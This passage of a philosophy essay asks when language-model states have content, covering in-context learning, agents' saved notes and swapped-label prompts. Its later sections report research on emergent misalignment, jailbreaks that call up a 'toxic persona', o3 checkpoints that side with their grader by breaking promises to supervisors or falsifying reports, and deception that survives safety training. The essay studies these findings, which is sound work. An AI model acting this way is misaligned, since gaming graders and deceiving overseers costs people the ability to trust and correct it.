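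The revision's word "select" raises another difficulty. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, distinguishes selection, which gives things functions, from sorting, which doesn't. Selection requires repeated cycles of copying, variation and interaction with an environment. Someone who keeps one of two hypotheses and discards the other has only sorted them, because neither hypothesis was copied. A model that settles on "name the capital" rather than "name the largest city" as it reads more examples seems to be only sorting too.

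Garson and Papineau deny that copying is required, so for them it is enough that one rival outlasts another because of some useful effect. But a guess that survives because it fits the examples has not yet had any effect outside the model. They could reply that effects inside the model count. A transformer computes a prediction of what follows "Turkey" before it reaches "Ankara", and its later activations can draw on both. So a model could in principle check its guesses against the rest of the prompt, much as Buckner's learner compares her expectations with what she sees next. The experiments on induction heads and task vectors don't show whether language models do this.

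### What a learning mechanism passes on

Theories of selected function have a similar problem with people, who form beliefs about things too new for natural selection to have affected how they think about them. Kingsbury's example is the belief that one is eating a jaffa, an orange-flavoured chocolate sweet.

Millikan's solution is that such beliefs have derived functions. Natural selection gave a function to the mechanism that produces beliefs, and each belief gets its own function from that mechanism. Millikan's best-known illustration is a chameleon whose colour-changing mechanism has the function of matching its skin to whatever it is sitting on. If it sits on a patterned carpet, its new skin pattern has the function of matching that carpet, even if no chameleon has ever looked like that before. (Real chameleons change colour largely for other reasons, but the example works anyway.)

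Shea accepts that some products of learning get specific functions in this way. Infants prefer to look at faces, which lets them learn to recognise particular people. Even if an infant learns to recognise a new person without feedback, the state that tracks this person has the function of tracking them, because evolution plausibly favoured the learning mechanism for tracking people by their faces.

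Other mechanisms pass on much less. In classical conditioning, an animal learns to associate one thing with another, such as a tone with food. The mechanism's evolutionary function is only to track something useful that correlates with patterns in the input. Shea says that until a new association affects behaviour, its functions are "highly indeterminate".

Whether this applies to in-context learning depends on whether pretraining selected the ability, which it very probably did. Suppose a document introduces a woman called Daphne Barrington and later repeats "Daphne". A model that relied on its weights alone might give "Barrington" a probability of 1 in 100,000 as the next word, a loss of about 11.5. A model that can look back through the document might give it a probability of 0.5, a loss of about 0.7. Such repetitions are common in text, so pretraining strongly favours weights that let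 a model learn from what it is reading.

The mechanism determines how specific the derived function is. Induction heads are like the infant's face learning. When they link "Daphne" to "Barrington", the resulting activations have the function of indicating what followed "Daphne" earlier in this text, and they misrepresent the text if something else did.

Lists of examples are harder to interpret. Suppose a writer pairs France with Paris and Turkey with Ankara, then asks about the Netherlands. The examples fit both capitals and seats of government, but the Dutch capital is Amsterdam and the government sits in The Hague. If the writer meant seats of government and the model answers "Amsterdam", was the internal state behind its answer mistaken?

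One could argue that the state is only about how such lists usually continue. Suppose that of every 100 documents containing such a list, 95 continue with Amsterdam and 5 with The Hague. Training raises a word's score by one minus its probability when that word occurs, and lowers the score by that probability when another word occurs. If a model gives Amsterdam a probability of 0.95, the 95 documents raise Amsterdam's score by 0.05 each and the other 5 lower it by 0.95 each, so the changes cancel. On average, then, pretraining doesn't change a model that matches the frequencies.

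But on each document, the model's success depended on the word that document's writer used. The frequencies were only its best guide to that word, as a face is an infant's best guide to who is there. An infant who takes her mother's twin for her mother makes a reasonable mistake, but still a mistake. By the same reasoning, the model's state is about the relation this writer is using, and it misrepresents that relation.

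Derived functions therefore give the better argument that states formed by a prompt have content, but a state's derived function is limited by the function of the mechanism that produces the state. If pretraining favoured in-context learning only because it helped predict words, the state is about which words the writer will pair rather than about countries or governments. This weakens the argument from colours, because the mechanism would pass on only the function of predicting which numbers a writer would put after "cyan". Preference tuning that rewards accurate answers might extend the mechanism's function beyond words to the world.

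Pretraining may also select a more limited ability than learning new relations. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites findings that in-context learning can stay restricted to the tasks in pretraining unless those tasks are diverse enough. Without that diversity, the mechanism's function would be to recognise a familiar task, and the states it produces would be about which familiar task the prompt contains.

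Shea's point about unused associations applies to the grids of words that Park and colleagues found in a model's activations. In Lepori and colleagues' tests, models could hardly use these grids. If a grid is only a by-product of copying, as Arditi argued, it has no function for pretraining to pass on. If it is a product of learning that the model has not yet used, it is like the animal's new association, and there may be no answer to whether it is about the grid, the walk or the order of the words.

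### Does the prompt only bring out what was already there?

If a prompt only helped a model recognise a task from pretraining, it would give the model's internal states no content. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes in-context learning in roughly this way. Wies, Levine and Shashua formalised the idea in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023). They assumed that pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, and proved that under mild further assumptions a model can efficiently learn one of those tasks from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. They concluded that in this setting, in-context learning has more to do with identifying a task than with learning it.

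That result assumes that the task was in the mixture. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models could also learn truly novel tasks from a prompt, and that their predictions almost always depended on the labels in the examples. But the models struggled to fully overcome preferences acquired in pretraining. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) likewise suggests that models can do some "real learning" in context, because they can infer functions from a continuous or combinatorial range as well as choose from a fixed set of skills. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, argue that in-context learning goes beyond memorising the training text but does not amount to an independent symbolic algorithm.

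The most direct treatment is de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025), which argues that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning but is not a robust way to learn. He used a standard definition, which requires a learner to be probably approximately right about new cases once it has seen enough examples. He gave four language models up to 100 examples each from nine families of formal tasks, of the kind computer scientists use to classify languages by their grammar. More examples improved accuracy. With many examples, the model and prompt style mattered little, but accuracy varied between formally similar tasks. De Wynter concluded that the models deduce patterns from regularities in the prompt and have a limited ability to generalise to unseen tasks.

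De Wynter also remarks that in-context learning "does not explicitly encode a given observation". This is closer to the philosophical question than his formal definition of learning, which concerns only how accurate a learner becomes. A system could meet that definition by looking up stored tasks, and Dretske's rat might fail it after learning to press the lever in one particular cage. Theories of selected function instead concern why a state is there. So a proof that in-context learning meets de Wynter's definition would not show that it gives states content, and his evidence that it generalises badly does not show that it cannot give them content.

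Sceptics hold that a list of countries and cities only activates a task the model has already learned, "name the capital". Even if they are right, the model enters a state that is correct if the list pairs countries with their capitals and mistaken otherwise. Similarly, when a person sees a cat, the cat activates a visual state that already has its content because of the person's history. On this view, the prompt doesn't give the model's state its content, but the model's activations can still be about the prompt.

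This reply doesn't cover every case. The bank might send a message to desk 7 if it mentions a card and arrived before 9 a.m., and to desk 4 otherwise. A model probably has states for cards and times from pretraining, but it is unlikely to have one for this rule. If a dozen examples lead the model to follow the rule, some new state or combination of states is correct only if the bank really uses that rule. One could say that this content is new only in the way a new sentence's meaning is, because it is built from familiar parts, but no past selection favoured this combination. A theory that requires a separate history for every content has trouble with this case, whereas Millikan's theory requires a history only for the mechanism that combines the parts.

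### Outputs that have consequences

Shea's learning clause requires feedback, and examples in a prompt are not feedback on anything the model has done but something more like demonstrations. Shea discusses people who copy a behaviour from others without getting any feedback. He says that feedback-based learning has not stabilised such a behaviour, though cultural evolution may have, if the behaviour spread through the person's group because of its results.

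Concluding that a prompt can never give a state content would be too strict. Kingsbury criticises Papineau's example of a child who learns the word "blue" because adults respond well when the child uses it correctly, pointing out that children learn the vocabulary of their first language without such responses, as long as people talk to them. If states needed feedback to have content, much of what children learn about words would have none. This is a good reason to accept derived functions, or something like them, for people as well as for models.

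Feedback also occurs within a single prompt when the model works as an agent, taking actions with software and seeing the results. Suppose an agent searching a database for a customer's payments asks for a column called "cust_id" and gets an error message. It then tries "customer_id", which works, and uses that name in its next 20 queries. The weights never change, but both attempts and their results remain in the context, the text available to the model.

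This comes close to Shea's second clause. The successful query seems to have contributed to the agent's disposition to write "customer_id" and to whatever internal state makes it write this. Shea allows a single episode to be enough, since some animals can learn from one trial. He also allows for learning from bad results. Rats swimming in a water maze learn to reach a platform because not reaching it is unpleasant, and the error message seems to play a similar part. His theory does not require an explanation of why a given kind of feedback has its effect, so it would not matter that a language model treats an error message as more text to read, whereas a rat dislikes cold water.

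Models have a strong tendency to copy from their context, so the agent might keep writing "customer_id" simply because it wrote it last time, not because the query succeeded. Researchers could test this by leaving the earlier query in the context and removing the evidence that it worked. Suppose the agent uses the name in 98 of 100 later queries when it can see that evidence. If it still used the name 97 times without the evidence, the success would explain almost nothing, but if the figure fell to 40, the success would explain much of the behaviour. Researchers could also replace the successful result with an error and see whether the agent looked for another name.

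Shea's definition sets no minimum duration for learning to give a state a function. Some philosophers may still object that an agent's disposition is too brief to have one, since it disappears when the task ends, whereas an infant who learns a face may remember it for years. But if a person remembered a telephone number for 20 seconds and got one digit wrong, we would still say the memory was about that number. An agent's context may also contain hundreds of actions and their results, far more feedback than many laboratory animals get before experimenters say they have learned something.

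The content lasts only briefly, which limits what it can explain. The state that leads to "customer_id" helps explain the agent's queries during this task, but not how the same model behaves for another user at the same moment. It is therefore better to attribute the new function to the agent in this context than to the model.

### Notes that an agent keeps

Some agents save notes in a file and reread them in later tasks, so what they learn can last for months. This makes it harder to say what has the content. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask in their blog post whether the content belongs to the base model, to the temporary state of the whole system or to a loop of tool use that extends over time.

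Suppose the agent writes a note, "The column is customer_id, not cust_id." The note is about the column because of what its words mean in English, and it would mean the same if nobody ever read it. It is harder to say what gives content to the activations that form when the model rereads it. On Millikan's theory, these activations, like others, get a function from the model's ability to use what it reads, so it makes no difference that the agent wrote the note itself. On Shea's theory, its authorship could matter, because the note may record which of the agent's own actions succeeded.

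An agent's file of notes could also go through something closer to natural selection. Kingsbury counts one thing as a copy or descendant of another only if they share properties, the first causes the second to exist, and the second has some of its properties because the first had them. Today's activations are not descendants of yesterday's, because the note caused both. But suppose the agent rewrites its whole file after each task, repeating the notes that helped, rewording some of them and dropping the ones that led to errors. The notes then form lineages, with copying, variation and different rates of survival. If they survive because of what they help the agent do, they have selected functions by a much stricter standard than Garson and Papineau's.

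That condition may not hold, because an agent could keep its notes out of habit or because it never deletes anything. In *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues examined systems that write small programs, store them and reuse them without fine-tuning. They found that many studies of such systems did not correct for the extra computation the systems use, so the measured gains may not come from the stored programs.

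For example, an agent without notes might complete 60 of 100 tasks with one attempt each, and 72 with two attempts. If an agent with notes completes 70 but uses as much computation as the agent that tries twice, the notes have not helped, even though it completes ten more tasks than the agent that tries once. Notes that don't help can still persist, but their usefulness doesn't explain why. In principle, researchers could easily test a single note by removing it, giving the agent the same amount of computation, and checking whether it does worse on the tasks the note was supposed to help with.

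### When "cat" means dog

Suppose a user gives a language model ten short descriptions of cats and dogs with the labels swapped. "It barks at the postman" has the label "cat", and "It purrs on the windowsill" has the label "dog". The user then writes "It fetches sticks" and leaves the label blank. A model that follows the examples will answer "cat". Suppose also that researchers had already found a feature D that is active for descriptions of dogs and normally makes the model more likely to write "dog". Does the prompt change what D is about?

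Real models do not always follow swapped labels. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested language models on eight standard datasets for classifying texts by sentiment or topic, with the labels flipped so that, for example, positive reviews were labelled "negative". The models frequently switched between memorised patterns and the rule in the prompt. On IMDB film reviews, small models consistently kept to the memorised pattern, while large models often followed the rule.

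Suppose the model sees 100 new descriptions of dogs, D is active for 95 of them, and the model answers "cat" for 80. If D is still about dogs, it is right 95 times, and most of the model's 20 failures come from not connecting D to the new label. If the prompt has made D about cats, D is wrong 95 times, and the model gives the requested answer 80 times because of D's errors. The first description is better because it explains the successes by D being right and shows where to look for the cause of the failures. D has a temporary new use, much as it would after fine-tuning in the bank's case A.

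Most theories agree about D but disagree about a second state, T. The model needs T, a temporary state that carries the swapped rule, to connect D to the other label. The table shows what each theory implies while the prompt lasts.

| Theory | What D is about | What T is about |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation during a learning period | Dogs | Nothing, unless reading the prompt counts as a learning period |
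| Recruitment | Dogs | Nothing, because the wiring has not changed |
| Functions from feedback | Dogs | Nothing at first, and the swapped rule once feedback has kept the model using it |
| Derived functions | Dogs | The labelling rule in this text |
| Where learning is heading | Dogs | Nothing, unless the model corrects T as it reads |
| Deployment functions | Dogs | The swapped rule, if the user wants the labels swapped |

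Only the entry for derived functions gives T content without adding a condition. It also allows T to be mistaken. If the user's actual rule was to write "cat" for any animal that lives outdoors, and all the dogs in the examples lived outdoors, then a T that led the model to write "cat" for an indoor dog would be wrong about this text.

A unit near the model's output is more puzzling. Suppose unit E makes the model more likely to write "dog" and, in ordinary text, is active after descriptions of dogs. With the swapped prompt, it is active after descriptions of cats. If E was about dogs beforehand, most historical theories imply that it still is. It would then misrepresent every cat as a dog, even though it helps the model give the answers the user asked for.

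E was probably always about the label "dog" being due next, not about dogs. If so, it is right both before and during the prompt, and a single content explains the model's success in both. In ordinary text, descriptions of dogs and the word "dog" occur together too consistently to tell these two contents apart, but the swapped labels separate them. So a prompt can provide evidence about what a state was already about, even if it gives the state no new content.

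The swap may also affect how the model reads. After the ten examples, the user might ask, "Does a dog need a lead?" If the model treats the question as being about cats, the word "dog" activates the model's cat feature. That would change what the word stands for in this conversation, but the features would keep their contents. Philosophers of language have long disagreed about how far a word's meaning depends on its context, and Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, argues that how transformers work suggests a new theory of the relation between context and meaning.

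Someone explaining a battle at dinner might say that the salt cellar is Napoleon and the pepper mill is Wellington. From then on, the salt cellar misrepresents Napoleon's position if it is on the wrong side of the bread basket. It got this content from one sentence, without feedback, and will lose it when somebody clears the table. Shea calls this kind of content derivative because it comes directly from what a person intends a thing to represent. So a thing can have content briefly and without feedback when a person's intentions supply it.

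The salt cellar is a good comparison for the word "cat" in the prompt, which stands for dogs because the user has arranged it that way, but a poor one for D. The counterpart of D is the speaker's idea of a salt cellar, which is about salt cellars throughout the story, as the speaker shows by passing the one that stands for Napoleon when a guest asks for the salt. The counterpart of T is the speaker's memory of which object stands for whom. That memory is about the arrangement on the table even though it lasts only an hour, and it doesn't need a separate intention to give it content.

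On Millikan's theory, the speaker's memory and the model's T both get their functions from abilities with long histories, but those histories are very different. People who misremember such arrangements misunderstand one another, which has consequences for them, whereas pretraining changed the model only in response to wrong word predictions. A critic who thinks prediction can give states only functions that concern text will accept that T is about how this text pairs descriptions with labels, but not that it is about how the user is classifying animals.

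When the prompt ends, T is gone and D produces the word "dog" again, just as the speaker goes back to using the salt cellar for salt. If an agent has saved a note that the labels are swapped, T will form again whenever the agent rereads the note, including in conversations with users who have not swapped any labels. T would misrepresent those users' labels, and deleting the note from the agent's file would fix the error.

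## How stable are the goals attributed to a trained model?

People often attribute a goal to an AI model because of what its training rewarded. If a bank trained an assistant by rewarding it whenever it solved a customer's problem, people would naturally say that the assistant aims to solve customers' problems, and expect it to do so in situations it never met in training. That expectation depends on the claim that past rewards fixed the content of some state inside the model, in the sense of what that state is for. If later training can change that content, an attribution that was once correct may become wrong.

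Reward can be a poor guide to a model's goal even before any further training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) mentions a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so the rewards were consistent with either goal.

The idea of content also has to be extended slightly to cover goals. The content of the bank's unit R determines when R is right or wrong, whereas the content of a goal determines when the goal has been met. A goal state in a model would be an internal state that leads the model to choose outputs likely to bring about some outcome, much as the worm's motor signal makes its muscles move it forward.

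### Three things that could happen to a goal

Suppose the bank's assistant has a state G that is more active for draft replies that would better solve the customer's problem, and the assistant sends the draft that activates G most. It solves the problem in 900 of every 1,000 conversations before another round of fine-tuning and in 600 afterwards.

One explanation is that G now represents a different outcome. Perhaps the new training rewarded closing cases, and G is now most active for drafts that will get a case closed. A polite reply that persuades the customer to give up would then meet the new goal.

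Another possibility is that G is still about solved problems but has less influence. Fine-tuning may have strengthened a separate state that favours short replies, so that the model now gives the short reply when the two conflict.

G and its influence may also be unchanged while a concept that the goal depends on has shifted. For example, if the assistant's concept of a customer has narrowed to account holders, it will turn away someone trying to settle a dead relative's affairs, even though it still aims to solve customers' problems.

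The fall from 900 to 600 fits all three explanations, but each predicts different failures. If G is now about closed cases, the assistant should fail mostly where a customer is easy to put off. If G has lost influence, it should fail mostly on problems that need a long answer. If the concept has narrowed, it should fail people without accounts. The remedies also differ. Rewarding longer replies might restore G's influence, but if the concept has narrowed, it would not help the bereaved relative.

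### Bad advice and bad characters

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on bad advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance. They tested the models on 44 prompts and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change.

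The effect also appeared when the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers. A reward is a single number, which contains far less information than a complete example of a bad answer. Getting broad misalignment from so little information suggested to them that training was drawing on something already in the model.

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text, which gave them a dictionary of 2.1 million features. They compared how active each feature was before and after the fine-tuning that made the model misaligned, took 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and steered the model with each one. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding one of these to the original GPT-4o made its answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned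 models made their answers better. The strongest feature responds to the speech of morally questionable characters in pretraining text, and they named it the toxic persona feature. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

Their explanation is that pretraining taught the model to portray the many kinds of character found in text. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthened the characters who would give such advice, because this made the training examples more probable. Those characters have other bad habits, which the model also acquired.

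The bad fine-tuning seems to have shifted GPT-4o among goals it could already portray, rather than giving an old state a new use. The toxic persona feature already produced malicious answers before that fine-tuning, which only made the feature more active. By contrast, the backtracking direction that Ward and colleagues found had no effect on the base model, so fine-tuning must have connected it to something new.

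Because the dictionary came from pretraining text, this method was unlikely to find a new goal. Later studies reduce that worry. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the persona structure before any misaligned model existed, and uses random directions as a control. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activations on the test questions, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), steered single features in four open-weight models. This raised misalignment to as much as 62 per cent, and steering also returned misaligned models almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection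 for texts connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the rival possibility that harmful fine-tuning changes a model's concepts, damaging its ability to keep characters apart. The assistant would then behave badly because the model no longer distinguishes it properly from the villains, as the bank's assistant failed people because its concept of a customer had narrowed. The paper proposes fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to answer questionnaires in the role of various characters just as the base model would. If the assistant still drifted towards the villains while the other characters remained distinct, a shift in weight between characters would be enough to explain the misalignment.

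Wang and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. They used secure code to fine-tune the GPT-4o that had learned to write insecure code. After 35 training steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1 per cent. After the same number of steps on correct health advice instead, the score was 0.5 per cent. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Health advice seems to have reduced the villains' influence on answers without removing the model's habit of writing insecure code, which had strengthened them.

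Thirty-five steps is far too few for weight decay to have much effect, so the states behind the malicious answers were probably still there. The reversal therefore changed their influence on the model's behavior, and it gives no reason to think that their meaning changed.

### Characters that a prompt can call up

A prompt can change a model's behavior in a similar way without changing its weights. One common type of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, tells the model to play a character with no rules. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature is strongly active on these jailbreaks. Similarly, in conversations, the main sarcasm features are most active when a user tells the model to be a sarcastic assistant.

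So a prompt and a round of fine-tuning can work through the same internal states, but the jailbreak's effect ends with the conversation, while fine-tuning's lasts longer. As with the swapped labels for cats and dogs, the prompt doesn't need to change what the feature is about, only to activate it.

Fine-tuning can also make a temporary character permanent. In the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, models were trained on answers from another model that had been prompted to give incorrect ones. Wang and colleagues note that this could be seen as distilling the misalignment from the prompt into the new model's weights. In their own reinforcement learning experiments, misalignment also emerged when a grader rewarded the model's own answers, so such distillation is not the only way to produce it.

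### Values from one stage of training to the next

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of training that researchers induce deliberately. To learn what ordinary training does, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four language models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through the usual stages after pretraining, first supervised fine-tuning and then preference tuning.

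At each checkpoint, the researchers asked the model 550 questions on 11 controversial topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral. In a sample of 100 answers, its classifications matched those of two of the researchers 92 per cent of the time.

Supervised fine-tuning had large and early effects. A small Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, became 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration within about 9 per cent of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks and answers, became 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more neutral. Nobody had designed either dataset to teach opinions, but the data had similar leanings. In WildChat, 72 per cent of the relevant examples were neutral, and in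 Alpaca, 67 per cent were supportive.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference tuning then changes little. Most of their results with two popular datasets fit this conclusion, but with a method called SimPO, support for action on climate change rose by 27 points, more than Alpaca had moved the Llama model on immigration. They attribute the general stability to the datasets, in which the better and worse answers mostly differ in style and take much the same position.

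They tested this explanation with 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answers were preferred, the method DPO made the small Llama model 53 points more likely to support immigration, SimPO made it 15 points more likely, and PPO, a form of reinforcement learning, had no effect. PPO penalises departures from the model's earlier behaviour, and weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. When the preferred answers went against the model's existing leaning, DPO moved it only part of the way towards them.

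These results show which positions a model's answers express, not what any internal state is about. WildChat's neutral answers came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model known for cautious replies, so the Llama model may have learned to speak cautiously without any change in its goals. The base models already gave answers of all three kinds, and tuning changed the mixture, so the results are better evidence of a shift among existing dispositions than of a new goal.

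Training on good conduct can also have broad effects. Researchers at OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios that called for traits such as honesty. They report improvements on dozens of tests of aligned behaviour, in areas beyond those they trained on, and say the gains persisted under adversarial prompts meant to undo them. Resistance to prompts does not imply resistance to further training, which Wang and colleagues showed can reverse a model's conduct in 35 steps.

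### Pleasing the grader

During reinforcement learning, an automated grader usually scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that does what they want will behave the same as a model that does whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

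The researchers wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and another authority prefers the opposite. For example, the grader might like list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users like ordinary loops. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences reversed, then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If each copy writes in the style the grader prefers in its documents, the model is sensitive to the grader.

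The documents have to set two authorities against each other because a model may infer what one wants from what the other wants. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it, through documents, that European law required comprehensions in code. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Its goal stayed the same, but its beliefs about how to meet it changed. Someone who watched only its code might have concluded that it now aimed to obey European law.

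The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, in a run without safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint. Copies of later checkpoints sided with the grader increasingly often against users, OpenAI's leadership and the law. The results changed much less across checkpoints when the documents set two of those other authorities against each other.

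They then tried the method on honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can finish its task only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
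| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. Højmark and colleagues usually measure such gaps in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a percentage near 0 can't fall much further and one near 100 can't rise much further. On that scale, the gap is about 0.7 at the early checkpoint and 4.2 at the late one. In a second test, where the model can falsify a report to regulators, the gap was also small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one.

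The early checkpoint of o3 already showed some sensitivity to the grader, so an existing disposition that gained influence explains the result at least as well as a change of goal from pleasing people to pleasing the grader. Højmark and colleagues also cite findings by Anthropic about its model Claude Fable 5. The difference inside that model between tasks that were easy and hard to cheat on grew during training, and steering against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its rewards. We would expect a representation to become more pronounced and help drive behaviour if training were recruiting it, in Dretske's sense. That would be a new use of an old state, but to be sure we would need to know what the representation did at the start.

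A change in the model's concept of a user could also produce this pattern. The method works only if that concept matches what the documents call users. Højmark and colleagues think it probably does, since any capable model has reason to represent the people it talks to. But they acknowledge that a great deal of reinforcement learning might reshape a model's concepts until ordinary documents no longer fit them. If o3's concept of a user had drifted in this way, documents about what users like would have less effect on its code. It would then seem to care more about the grader than about users, even if it wanted to please users as much as before.

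The comparisons without the grader partly address this. If only the concept of a user had drifted, users should have fallen relative to OpenAI's leadership during training, and they fell only a little. But if all the other concepts had drifted equally while the concept of the grader stayed the same, the results would look the same as those Højmark and colleagues report.

The evidence from o3 comes from a single training run. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may not have made it sensitive to its grader, or the documents may not have worked on it. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get reliable results and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

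### Traits that spread without a reward

Explaining changes in the goals attributed to a model requires explaining why training makes some of its tendencies more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a formal framework for measuring the pressures in reinforcement learning that make a trait more common.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses an older tool, the Price equation from evolutionary biology, for the same purpose. The equation splits the change in how common a trait is into selection, which depends on whether things with the trait do better than things without it, and transmission, which is change in the trait itself as it is passed on.

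Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user. The flattering answers earn an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.4, perhaps because flattery tends to accompany fuller explanations. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, flattering answers will make up 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2), or 60 per cent. That 10-point rise is selection, because it happens without any answer changing. If a tenth of the flattering answers also stopped being flattering during training, the share would end at 54 per cent, and the 6-point loss would be transmission.

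*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* reports this kind of selection in a small artificial model. The reward depended only on the quality of an action, but training made a trait more common if it correlated positively with quality and rarer if it correlated negatively. Training could not increase a trait that none of the model's possible actions displayed.

The distinction between selection and transmission resembles the one between a shift among existing goals and a change in a goal. It also complicates inferring goals from rewards. Suppose a tendency to please the grader spreads because it occurs alongside careful work, which earns the reward. According to theories of selected function, training has given that tendency no function, since its own effects did not cause it to spread. The tendency will still influence what the model does, but someone who inferred the model's goals from its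 rewards would miss it.

The variety of training tasks may also matter. *Physics of RL*, a post about a mathematical toy model, predicts that reasoning about reward is more likely to take over when reinforcement learning is more diverse. Suppose a model tries a trick that suits one particular task in 50 of every 1,000 attempts at that task, and reasons about what the grader wants in 1 of every 1,000 attempts at any task. If the two are equally successful, training on that task alone strengthens the trick 50 times as often. With 100 tasks, each with its own trick, and 1,000 attempts at each, the model uses each trick 50 times but reasons about the grader 100 times, so training strengthens that reasoning twice as often as any one trick.

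If this is right, some changes of goal come from the accumulation of many kinds of training rather than from any single round. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the related point that the character a model acquires in early fine-tuning may not be stable under later reinforcement learning. It argues that training constrains a model's motives less than its actions, because many motives can lead to the same rewarded action.

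### What the theories of function imply for goals

How long a goal attribution lasts depends on which part of a state's history fixes its content. If recent history fixes it, we would have to redo attributions after every substantial round of fine-tuning, and the new ones can be surprisingly narrow. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about cars, training strengthened the toxic persona feature because it helped produce that advice, so producing it is the feature's recent function. The model's suggestion to rob a bank would be a side effect, like the sound a heart makes. Someone who updated the attribution on this basis would conclude that the model aimed to mislead motorists, and would not expect it to recommend bank robbery. The feature's older history predicts the model's behavior better, because the feature developed by predicting how unpleasant characters talk about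 all kinds of subjects.

Recent-history theories also give odd results for Bhatia and colleagues' models. The penalty in PPO pushes a model back whenever it departs from its earlier behaviour, so a supportive stance on immigration that survives PPO has been recently maintained. SimPO has no such penalty, so if its training pairs don't differ in stance, it merely leaves a supportive stance alone. The two models could give the same answers, yet on these theories only the PPO model would have a state whose recent history gave it the function of supporting immigration. Even there, the penalty preserved the stance because it resembled the earlier model's, and would have preserved opposition just as well if the earlier model had opposed immigration.

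Original-history theories make goals more durable, but on a strict version, fine-tuning can add goals only where it creates a new state. Most of the evidence suggests that fine-tuning instead relies on states formed in pretraining, which rewarded only the prediction of text. A strict original-history theorist would therefore have to say that the states behind an assistant's helpfulness still have the function of predicting text, and that fine-tuning gave them no goal of helping anyone.

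Such a goal might also persist without affecting what the model does. Suppose an early round of fine-tuning creates a state for keeping promises, and later training rewards finishing tasks until promises no longer affect the model's behavior. On the original-history view, the model still has the goal of keeping its promises. Such a state might not survive, however, if a speculative argument in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also applies to it. The argument concerns models that seek reward only as a means to a hidden long-term goal. The reasoning that connects reward to the hidden goal never affects what the model does in training, so it might gradually disappear and leave a model that simply seeks reward. If unused goals tend to disappear in the same way, the original-history view would seldom attribute a goal that does nothing, though one could still persist in weights that a developer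 has frozen.

If old and new functions coexist, a model's goals will accumulate and some will conflict. The late o3 checkpoint seems to fit. In one attempt, the model wrote in its reasoning that the leadership treats any broken promise as a failure and that the grader runs tests, and then it broke the promise to pass them. Coexistence can explain this as a case where both considerations influenced the model and the stronger one won. Hubinger and colleagues reported in 2024 that deceptive behaviour trained into language models could persist through safety training, as coexistence would lead us to expect. But coexistence makes it too easy to attribute goals. A model fine-tuned ten times could have ten goals, and we could not predict what it will do next from a list of them unless we also knew how much influence each one had.

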